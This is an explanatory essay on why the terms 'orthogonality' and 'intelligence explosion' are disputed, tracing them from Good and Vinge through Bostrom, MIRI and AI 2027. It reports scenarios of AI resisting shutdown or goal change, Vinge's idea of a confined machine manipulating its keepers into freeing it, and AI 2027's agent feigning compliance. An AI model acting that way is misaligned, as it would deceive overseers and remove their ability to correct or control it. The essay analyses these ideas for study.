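# Why the terms "orthogonality" and "intelligence explosion" are disputed in debates about AI risk

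## What do the two terms mean, and what argument do they belong to?

The orthogonality thesis and the intelligence explosion are two ideas from the debate about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, including a pointless or harmful one. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems help build better AI systems at an accelerating pace and soon far exceed human ability. Writers who warned about AI in the 2000s and 2010s often used both as premises in one argument that machines might take control of the future away from people. Critics dispute both the ideas and the names given to them.

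### Intelligence and goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University, named the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning". This is narrower than the ordinary meaning, which also includes things like wisdom or a sense of what is worth doing. A machine is intelligent in Bostrom's sense if it is good at finding ways to bring about a given result, whatever the result. Computer scientists often use the word similarly. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), for example, uses a definition of intelligence as an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that acts in pursuit of goals. Bostrom chose the narrow sense because he wanted to predict what different systems would do, and a system can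 be very effective without being reasonable or good.

An agent pursues its final goals for their own sake and its instrumental goals because they help it reach another goal. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, which goes back to Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing a goal system and end up with a superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses humans in nearly all intellectual tasks, whose top goal is to make paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change that goal. Making paperclips is its final goal. Getting steel, electricity and factory space are instrumental goals, and it would drop any of them that stopped helping it make paperclips.

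The orthogonality thesis holds that, in Bostrom's words, "more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with ..." It denies most people's first reaction, which is that a very intelligent machine would surely see that paperclips are a silly thing to devote the universe to. The name comes from geometry, where orthogonal lines meet at right angles. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, describe a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where every point stands for a possible agent. They doubt that either intelligence or goals fall along a single dimension, so the graph is only a metaphor.

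The words "in principle" matter a great deal in Bostrom's sentence. *Orthogonality thesis*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes the thesis as a claim about the space of possible designs. That space contains both AIs that make paperclips and AIs that are nice, and the thesis gives no information about which of them anyone would want to build. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, also defends a stronger form, which holds that an agent pursuing a goal need not be more complicated or defective than the goal requires.

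### The explosion

Orthogonality does not explain how a machine could become capable enough for its goals to matter so much. The intelligence explosion is one explanation. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that accelerates and soon produces systems far more capable than humans.

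The statistician I. J. Good used the phrase "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and the philosopher David Chalmers later laid out the reasoning in steps in *The Singularity* (2010). If people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, Chalmers argued, it can design a better machine than any they could design. Because people designed it, it can therefore design a machine better than itself, and its successor can do the same. He distinguished three levels: human-level AI; AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and AI as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He thought each would follow the previous one within decades, unless a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate effort prevented it.

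A change that takes decades is rather slow to be called an explosion. In 2003, Bostrom thought the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence might take "days rather than years". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, describes AI that could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. So two people who both expect an intelligence explosion may expect quite different events.

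The related terms "takeoff" and "singularity" add to the confusion. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and people call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, distinguishes a fast takeoff from an intelligence explosion. Human engineers might produce a sudden leap in ability without self-improvement, and self-improvement might begin gradually. "Singularity" is an older and looser word for a future break in history caused by technology. Some writers use it for an intelligence explosion, and others for fast technological change in general. According to AISafety.info, it has largely dropped out of use among people who work on alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend.

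### The argument

The classic argument also needs a third idea, instrumental convergence, which is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means. Bostrom argued that achieving certain instrumental goals "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a wide range of final goals and situations, and he inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed five such goals: preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring resources.

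The paperclip maximiser has a use for all five. If someone switches it off, it makes no more paperclips. If someone changes its final goal, the future will probably contain fewer of them, so by its present goal the change is a loss. Better technology makes more paperclips from the same steel. Even a modest goal may not remove the appetite for resources. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips, Bostrom noted, could go on acquiring equipment to check and recheck that it really had 32, as long as the checking cost it nothing it cared about. People come into this as a possible threat to the plan, and also as raw material. The institute that Yudkowsky co-founded put it bluntly in MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013): you are "made of atoms it can use for something else". (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley.)

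With that in place, the argument goes as follows.

1. AI reaches roughly human level. Neither term supports this step.
2. AI improves itself and outstrips human control. The intelligence explosion supports the improvement. The loss of control takes further argument.
3. Its goals need not be good ones. This is what the orthogonality thesis supports.
4. Almost any goal gives it reasons to seek resources and resist correction. The support here comes from instrumental convergence, and neither of the two disputed terms supplies it.
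5. So the outcome may be catastrophic. Neither term establishes this alone, and even together they leave gaps.

Writers divide the argument differently. Müller and Cannon, who think it fails, reconstruct it with just two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. MIRI's 2013 list had five theses, with the intelligence explosion, orthogonality and instrumental convergence as separate entries. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), surveying the arguments in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the important thing is that AI systems be very good at tasks useful for gaining power. None of these versions requires machines to be conscious or have humanlike feelings.

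### Where the argument needs more than the two terms

Chalmers said explicitly that the claim that human-level AI will arrive needs its own argument. His main argument was that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. Someone can accept everything Good wrote about what happens after human-level AI arrives and still think it is far off.

Loss of control is a bigger gap in the argument, because a very capable machine might have rivals, or people might contain it. In his 2014 summary of Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher stated as a separate thesis that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over every other intelligence. A fast explosion would make that more plausible, since the leader would have pulled away before anyone caught up. But the thesis doesn't follow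 just from machines improving machines, which could just as well happen in many places at once.

Orthogonality implies only that an AI's goals need not be good, so a further premise is needed to show that they will probably be bad. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses a premise he calls alignment difficulty, which holds that it is hard to give an artificial agent the values one wants, or at least hard to be confident of success before the agent is deployed. MIRI argued that human values are complex, so a goal picked at random would almost never include them, and fragile, so a goal system that is 90% right may secure far less than 90% of what people care about. Bales and colleagues look instead to how developers train AI. A developer may accidentally reward the wrong behaviour, or a system may learn a goal that fits its training but makes it behave badly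 in new situations.

These premises are the main reason the argument makes a bad outcome seem likely, and they are much easier to doubt than orthogonality. Tarsney, who has some sympathy for the argument, thinks it is unclear whether alignment will be hard.

The step about resources and correction is also open to challenge. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits Bostrom's thesis into separate claims: that power is useful for many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Thorstad would find money useful for many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI might likewise have several goals that restrain one another. Thorstad argues that the leading arguments establish only the first claim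 and assume the others. That seems a fair criticism of Bostrom's wording, which moves from "useful" to "likely to be pursued" within a single sentence. The criticism is less damaging to the paperclip maximiser example, which stipulates that the AI cares about only one thing. But anyone relying on that example has to show that real systems would resemble it. They would also have to show that real systems will have goals in the relevant sense at all, which Bales and colleagues treat as an open question.

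Tarsney's own treatment is more formal and reveals a link between instrumental convergence and the intelligence explosion. He models an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected value by its own estimate, and supposes that its final goals are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured beforehand. Roughly, an instrumental goal is convergent if such an agent is more likely than not to pursue it. Power is convergent in this sense, but often the agent's options can't be ranked by power without already knowing its final goals, and in those cases convergence predicts nothing. It predicts more when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, and an intelligence explosion is one of the few scenarios in which an agent would have that chance. Bostrom's 2012 paper follows a similar pattern. His examples of unlimited expansion concern a superintelligence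 without serious rivals, and he conceded that competition complicates the picture in ways nobody yet understood well. This is probably a large part of why the explosion and the claims about goals seemed to belong together.

### Can the argument do without them?

The argument for AI risk can be made without an intelligence explosion. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes it in six claims, none of which involves an explosion: (1) by 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some of the misaligned ones will seek power over people; (5) this will grow until humanity has lost power altogether; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently destroys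 humanity's prospects. Bales and colleagues list other ways to reach the same end without runaway improvement. Software is easy to copy, so a large population of merely capable AIs might gain power by numbers, or people might simply hand over more and more decisions because the systems are useful. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* also treats an explosion as only one possible route to losing control. An explosion would add speed, which might leave people very little time to notice a bad goal and correct it.

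Orthogonality is harder to remove from the argument. If high intelligence guaranteed good goals, Carlsmith's version would fail along with Bostrom's, because the most capable systems would align themselves. But the argument only requires that the systems companies actually build could be highly capable and have dangerous goals. One could believe that while rejecting Bostrom's general claim that a superintelligence could have *almost any* goal.

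People who argue about these two terms are often arguing about different things. Some dispute whether the claims are true, that is, whether intelligence and goals can vary independently, and whether self-improvement would speed up or run into limits. Others dispute the words. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the term "orthogonality" lets a modest claim about what is possible pass for a claim about what is likely. The essay treats this as a motte and bailey, which means defending a weak claim when challenged while relying on a stronger one the rest of the time. Still other disputes are about how these ideas affected the community that adopted them, including which research seemed urgent and who came to distrust whom. A person can think the orthogonality thesis is true but badly named, or expect an intelligence explosion and still believe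 that the field's early preoccupation with it did harm.

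## How did the intelligence explosion become central to arguments about AI risk?

People worried about machines taking over before the idea of an intelligence explosion was in circulation. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Alan Turing (1951), a founder of computer science, told listeners to a BBC radio discussion programme that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should at some stage expect them "to take control". He reasoned that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another of Turing's warnings from 1951, in which he said that people might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but that humans would still "feel greatly humbled" as a species.

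Turing's version requires only that machines come to think better than people do, not that any machine design a better one. That could take a century, which would give people time to get used to it or to object.

### Good's inference

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, added the idea of a feedback loop. Histories usually date it to his 1965 paper, as Burden and colleagues (2023) do in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. But he had already described it in a lecture at an IBM research laboratory in December 1958, and IBM printed the lecture the next year. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) argued that once engineers have a good enough machine, they can use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" will clearly occur. He wrote that the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and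 he thought the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

He also expected the change to be abrupt. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it neared a "critical size", so there would be only a short time between having no very good machine and having a great many. He favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. Much of the later debate about AI risk already appears on the last page of his lecture, which is mostly about artificial neurons.

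In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers first building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for slightly more, that of a baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He thought a ceiling on machine intelligence was possible but unlikely.

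The famous version of the intelligence explosion argument is a single paragraph in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), a long paper about memory and meaning that grew out of talks in October 1962 and January 1963. The paragraph first defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. This part of the argument is hard to fault because the conclusion follows almost entirely from the definition.

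Good then wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. This is a much bigger step. A machine that can design one better machine may not start a long series of improvements, let alone an accelerating one. Each improvement has to make the next one easier to find, or at least not much harder, and someone has to build the new designs and pay for them. Good's argument most needed support here, and researchers who build growth models of AI are still mainly trying to settle whether the returns would stay high enough to sustain the improvements.

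Good then says that the explosion would leave human intelligence far behind. But by his definition, the first ultraintelligent machine is already far ahead before it designs anything, so the explosion only widens the gap. In *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky made the related point that ultraintelligence is enough to start an explosion but probably far more than is necessary. The starting point matters for the argument about risk because an explosion that needs an ultraintelligent machine to set it off can't explain how anyone gets such a machine. Later writers mostly wanted an explosion that begins with something more modest, which can explain this.

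Good concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is odd because people would rely on the machine to tell them how to control it, so it would have to be trustworthy before they knew how. When Chalmers quoted the passage in 2010, he stopped just before these words, although he discussed control at length elsewhere in the paper.

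People who quote the paper also tend to leave out its opening sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good was arguing that the machine should be built soon. He took an economist's estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested valuing the machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes". He added that "the sign is uncertain". The machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, but it might also make humanity redundant. The paper is a proposal with a serious caveat, so people who cite it purely as an early warning are reading it selectively. Good later changed his mind. James Barrat reported in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that in 1998 Good suspected the word "survival" in the opening sentence should be "extinction".

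### Solomonoff's equations and Vinge's runaway

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff tried to supply the step that Good had only asserted. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined a time when machines equal to human computer scientists are cheap enough to buy in large numbers. Let $c$ be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together, with $c = 1$ at the start. Let $x$ be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let $R$ be the rate of spending on machines. Then

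$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = Ac.$$

The first equation says that the community grows as fast as money can buy new members. The second says that the growth rate of computing power per dollar is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff chose the constant $A$ so that a community of fixed size would double the computing power per dollar every four years, which was roughly the trend he saw. Putting the equations together gives

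$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{A(c^2 - 1)}{2} + R.$$

The $c^2$ makes this an explosion, because it causes the community to reach infinite size in a finite time. If growth were proportional to $c$, the community would grow exponentially but remain finite at any given date. At his middle rate of spending ($R = 0.1$), reaching infinity takes about 11 years. Spending ten times as much shortens this to between four and five years, and spending a tenth as much lengthens it to more than 21.

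Solomonoff wrote that infinite results usually mean the equations have stopped applying, and he claimed only that hundredfold growth in those 11 years seemed very likely. He identified the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper as the weak point. A series of new technologies had lowered the cost so far, but his belief that undiscovered ones would continue the trend was only "a faith based on performance of the past". By his figures, the 11 years would begin around 2025.

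Solomonoff worried that an intelligence explosion would cause "future shock", though the machines in his account pose no threat of their own. He listed the inventions and discoveries of the previous century, from relativity and cars to fusion bombs and lasers, and asked readers to imagine receiving all of them in one year. People had handled nuclear energy badly even with decades to think about it. He hoped that the machines would help by explaining new technologies and predicting their effects on society. Turing, by contrast, had imagined machines taking over without an intelligence explosion.

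Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, linked the intelligence explosion to AI risk at a symposium sponsored partly by NASA. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of "the human era" shortly after. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He credited Good with capturing "the essence of the runaway" but complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

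Vinge was in effect attacking the word "docile". He argued that locking the machine up would not work. If you were confined to your house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than you and allowed you only limited contact with the outside, then over some years of your time you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. He also doubted that building rules into the machine's mind would work, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than a machine without them, and competition would favour the dangerous kind. Competition would also defeat a ban, because a country that outlawed the technology would just ensure that someone else got it first. He considered the physical extinction of humanity possible, and not necessarily the worst outcome.

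Vinge's argument about competition has aged well. His argument about confinement assumes, without defending it, that the machine would want to get out. He asks readers to imagine themselves locked in a house, where a person would want to escape. There was no standard answer to why a machine would want the same until nearly two decades later, when Bostrom's 2012 paper made its claims about goals.

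Vinge also gave the event the name it kept for a while, the "singularity". He took the word from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had used it in conversation in the 1950s for a point where accelerating technology would change human affairs beyond recognition. Vinge reserved it for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, whether through AI or another route. He suggested that computer networks might "wake up", biologists might improve the human brain, or people might work so closely with computers that the combination counted as superhuman. He thought this last route might well be easier than pure AI.

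### Three singularities and one institute

The word "singularity" soon took on meanings beyond Vinge's definition. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made it famous with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which extrapolated trends in computing and dated the singularity to 2045. Burden and colleagues recount that Kurzweil was far more optimistic than Vinge about humans staying in control. The astronomer Martin Rees placed both men at or beyond "the visionary fringe" and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture.

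By then, Yudkowsky had been writing about the subject for a decade. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In a post on the institute's blog, Yudkowsky (2007) complained that people were mashing different ideas into "Singularity paste" and separated them into schools, each with a modest claim and a strong one.

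| School | Modest claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide | Progress follows smooth curves, so one can date future inventions, including AI | Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future very strange | Predicting a superhuman mind takes a mind at least as smart, so nobody can predict what comes after | Vinge |
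| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction | Good, Yudkowsky |

He observed that the modest claims support one another, but the strong ones tend to conflict. For example, extrapolating today's computing trends past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099 contradicts both other schools. Nobody can make such a forecast if the event horizon is real, and progress will outpace the old trend if there is an intelligence explosion.

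The scheme classifies ideas better than it classifies the people who held them. Vinge's 1993 essay, for example, also describes the feedback loop, with intelligent entities creating still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". But the distinction was useful, because evidence about Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip) bears directly on Kurzweil's forecasts and only indirectly on Good's argument.

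The institute preferred the intelligence explosion partly because Yudkowsky wanted a thesis with premises and a conclusion, and he thought that many definitions of the singularity had neither. His colleagues were also "Moore's Law agnostics", in the words of a post from inside the institute. The institute's purpose was probably another reason. Burden and colleagues describe how it set out to build a safe superintelligent AI itself, and only later turned to the dangers of anyone building one. In Yudkowsky's early "default scenario", the first self-modifying AI to surpass humans would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". Its goals would then decide the future, so a few people who worked out the right goals beforehand could matter enormously. The other schools of thought about the singularity left such people with less to do. On the strong accelerating-change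 view, technology advances on a predictable schedule whatever a small institute does. And if nobody can predict a superhuman mind at all, nobody can tell whether a design for one is safe. Outsiders have good reason to check the argument for an intelligence explosion carefully, because it made a tiny organisation look extremely important, though that is no reason to think it false.

The word "singularity" became a nuisance because people associated it with Kurzweil. The journalist John Horgan recalled in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that a 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because Horgan had taken him for a disciple of Kurzweil. *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*, a post from inside the institute, describes a possible supporter who sent the institute's summary of its work to an AI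 researcher. The researcher saw the word and replied with a critique of Kurzweil's curves, apparently without reading the summary, which didn't mention them. The post proposed testing other names but predicted that no change would come within a year.

In January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2013) explained that Singularity University had acquired its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and that the two organisations had agreed on a new name to avoid "brand confusion". It added that the name suited its shift towards technical research, and that researchers had told it they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name. It didn't say that the word "singularity" had misled people, though the earlier post shows that this was a concern inside the institute. *The Singularity Wars*, an essay on LessWrong, later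 congratulated MIRI on ditching "two taboo words at once", the other apparently being "artificial intelligence". MIRI still worked on the intelligence explosion under its new name, and the same essay describes its focus as lowering the chance of a bad one and raising the chance of a good one.

### From philosophy journals to a bestseller

While the institute was having trouble with its name, the idea it favoured most, the intelligence explosion, was becoming respectable. Chalmers presented the main themes of his analysis at the 2009 Singularity Summit and published it the next year in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He turned Good's paragraph into an argument with numbered premises, so readers who disagreed with the conclusion had to decide which premise to reject.

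Chalmers also repaired a weakness in Good's argument. In 1962 the computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as clever as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, but this was little more than a guess. Chalmers asked instead whether the method that produces human-level AI is *extendible*, meaning that people can improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence but offers no obvious way to go further. If programmers reach human level by a method they can keep improving, going beyond that level is much more plausible.

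Chalmers also distinguished an intelligence explosion from a *speed explosion*, an argument he traced to Solomonoff. Suppose that human-level AIs design the chips they run on and take two years to double the chips' speed. The next doubling takes one year, because the AIs now think twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. If this pattern continued, the doubling times would add up to four years, at which point the speed would in theory be infinite. The AIs would think faster without becoming more intelligent. Vinge had doubted how much speed alone could achieve, remarking that a thousand years of dog thoughts might contain no human insight. According to the Alignment Forum's summary, Chalmers concluded that people must negotiate an explosion very carefully by building the right values into the first AIs.

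People from the institute then wrote for academics themselves. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and that vastly superhuman AI might well follow through an intelligence explosion. They said an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits. In a companion chapter on machine ethics, Muehlhauser and Helm summarized the combined argument, warning that an unstoppable AI could be disastrous if its goals differ from ours.

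The argument assumes that a machine doesn't automatically acquire the right aim as it becomes intelligent. Good had implied this in 1958 when he said that people would have to give the machines the right aim. Bostrom's 2012 paper named the assumption the orthogonality thesis and defended it. Instrumental convergence supplied a reason why a machine with quite ordinary goals might try to escape the kind of confinement Vinge described.

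Yudkowsky's "Five theses", which he published on MIRI's blog in May 2013, made the intelligence explosion and orthogonality parts of a single case. The list was also an argument for a research programme. He concluded that programming a self-improving AI with a "grab-bag" of things that seem like good ideas would end badly. For example, aliens who shared almost all human values but got bored much less easily might devote most of their computing power to replaying one perfect experience over and over with slightly different pixel colours. He thought human values were fragile in this way, so MIRI's main concern was less that bad people might build AI first than that nobody knew how to make a self-modifying AI with "known, stable preferences".

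If both ideas hold, designers have to get the goal right before they start, and they may have only one try. This moves the argument from saying that AI could be dangerous to saying that researchers should solve the problem of goals now, in theory, before the machines exist. It explains a good deal about how MIRI spent the following years.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) took the argument to the general public. He gave the speed of an intelligence explosion its own chapter and discussed at length how one project might gain a decisive lead, a question that the economist Robin Hanson had debated with Yudkowsky in 2008. Bostrom had already made the case in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century, based largely on estimates of the brain's computing power. The 2014 book reached far more readers. Bill Gates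 and Elon Musk praised it, and in January 2015 Musk gave 10 million dollars to the Future of Life Institute for research on AI safety.

It is hard to say how much the book achieved by itself. Burden and colleagues write only that the publicity "may have contributed" to the growth in research and funding. The book appeared two years after deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had begun to produce striking results, and they credit both the book and deep learning with drawing people and money into the field.

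### The return in 2025

Not all the newcomers adopted the earlier view. Burden and colleagues write that after *Superintelligence*, researchers questioned its assumptions and ran more experiments on existing systems. For some years, people could work on AI safety without thinking much about an intelligence explosion.

In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) revived the idea of an intelligence explosion in the form of a story. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, trains a series of AI agents to be especially good at AI research. *AI 2027* measures the effect with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company makes as much research progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. OpenBrain reaches 1.5 with its first agent, 3 with its second, and later 10. During 2027, its systems go from doing most of a research engineer's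 job to surpassing humans at everything. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this roughly their median guess and say that it could plausibly happen about five times faster or slower.

This mechanism differs from Good's, which begins with an ultraintelligent machine. The loop here starts with unreliable coding assistants and runs through better training methods, at first with human researchers managing teams of AIs. This account also includes a limit that Good left out. If the cost of training a given model has been halving every year and the research-speed multiplier jumps to 100, the cost would then halve every 3.65 days, "but not for long". Research that would have reached its limits in five to ten years at the ordinary pace would reach them in roughly 18 to 37 days.

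The goals have changed as well. In "AI 2027", they result from failed training rather than from someone typing in a foolish goal by mistake. OpenBrain tries to train its fourth agent to follow a written specification but can't check whether the training has worked. The agent pretends to comply while it prepares to shape its successor.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had led MIRI since 2015, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The book presents the old argument to a mass audience, with a similar change of emphasis. They argue that because companies grow modern AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece, the systems will end up with strange preferences that nobody chose, and that a superintelligence with such preferences would kill everyone. AI improving AI is one way to reach superintelligence, but their conclusion is about what happens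 once it exists. They think a slow route would save no one unless people used the time to stop.

By then AI companies were using the vocabulary too. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, opened his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He called AI's help with AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and expected the takeoff to feel fairly gradual. The essay thus included ideas from all three of Yudkowsky's schools. The next month, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had begun to see glimpses of its systems improving themselves, and Anthropic discussed the prospect in *When AI Builds Itself*. The institute had treated self-improving AI mainly as a hazard, but it was now partly a business plan, which is closer to how Good had opened his 1965 paper.

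### Logic, institutions or events?

Logic alone can't have been enough to make the intelligence explosion central to arguments about AI risk. By the end of 1958, Good had described the self-improvement loop, the danger of extinction and the need for the right aims, but hardly anyone built on these ideas for decades. In 1965 he remarked that it was curious how seldom the point came up outside science fiction. Nearly thirty years later, Vinge still thought that science fiction writers had been the first to feel its impact.

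The idea spread even though its forecasts were wrong. In 1958 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or until some time between about 1972 and 1988. He later predicted 1978, and then some time before the end of the century. Open Philanthropy (2016), a large funder of AI safety work, reviewed old predictions about AI and counted the 1958 lecture as apparently forecasting an explosion within a few decades. The missed dates did surprisingly little to discredit the idea, perhaps because the inference itself doesn't include a date.

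Institutions made more difference in the years up to 2014. Kurzweil's singularity was better known, but a small, closely connected group made the intelligence explosion the standard premise in arguments about AI risk. The institute's conference gave Chalmers his first audience for the paper. Muehlhauser ran the institute from 2011 to 2015, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits him with improving its standing among donors, AI researchers and the young effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most useful ways of doing good. He then went to work for Open Philanthropy, which had given MIRI over $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's page. Those grants began only in 2016, so funders helped to sustain and spread an argument that the group had already put together.

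Institutions explain the revival less well. Altman and Zuckerberg could see without Bostrom's help that AI could write code, and their companies had commercial reasons to want it to do research. Advances in AI had given the explosion a concrete starting point, which Good and Yudkowsky had been unable to offer. But watching AI speed up AI research teaches an engineer something about the feedback loop and very little about the other half of the argument, the claim that a superintelligence could have almost any goal.

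## Is "orthogonality" a misleading name?

Writers on AI risk use the word "orthogonality" for at least four different claims, and three of them could be true whether or not anyone is in danger. Critics of the name mostly complain that people defend the weakest claim and then reason as if they had established a stronger one.

Bostrom stated the weakest claim, that a highly intelligent agent with almost any goal could exist. Yudkowsky's explainer *Orthogonality thesis*, originally a page on the website Arbital, calls this the weak form and uses the phrase "there exists at least one possible agent such that". To refute the claim for paperclips, someone would therefore have to show that no possible agent is both very intelligent and devoted to making them.

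Yudkowsky's strong form adds that such an agent needs no special complication or defect. He imagines aliens who credibly offer a million dollars for every paperclip. A person who accepted would have no particular difficulty working out how to make a great many paperclips, and would still remember to eat. According to the strong form, an agent that simply wanted paperclips could be at least as good at making them as someone who wanted the money. The strong form would be false if an agent could only keep wanting paperclips by having a blind spot that hid their pointlessness from it and also made it a worse engineer. The goal itself must still be achievable, which rules out goals such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

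Independence is the statistical claim that learning how intelligent an agent is gives you no information about what it wants. Careful writers rarely assert this outright, but short explanations often come close. calebp wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that "intelligence and motivation are not dependent on each other". The forum's own entry, *Orthogonality thesis*, defines the thesis as the view that the two are "not mutually interdependent". The entry's next sentence describes what an agent "could in principle" combine, as if that meant the same thing.

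Some people also read the word as a prediction that advanced AI will probably have goals that are bad for humanity. The philosopher William MacAskill came close to this in *What We Owe the Future*. Describing the AI in the scenario most associated with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he wrote, "Almost certainly, its aims would not be the same as humanity's aims." This is the claim that would justify alarm, and the other three don't imply it, even together.

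### A hundred hypothetical AIs

Suppose developers have built 100 AIs, half of them highly capable, and someone sorts them by whether they are benevolent.

| | Benevolent | Not benevolent |
|---|---|---|
| Highly able | 45 | 5 |
| Less able | 20 | 30 |

Every cell contains some AIs, so high ability can go with either kind of goal. But ability and goals are far from independent in this group, since 90% of the highly able AIs are benevolent, compared with 40% of the others. Learning that an AI from the group is highly able should therefore raise your estimate of the chance that it is benevolent from 65% to 90%.

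If we swap the columns, 5 of the able AIs are benevolent and 45 are not, while 30 of the less able AIs are benevolent and 20 are not. Learning that an AI is highly able should now lower your estimate of the chance that it is benevolent from 35% to 10%. The possibility claim is still true, so someone who knows only that the orthogonality thesis is true, in Bostrom's sense, cannot tell which of these two worlds they live in.

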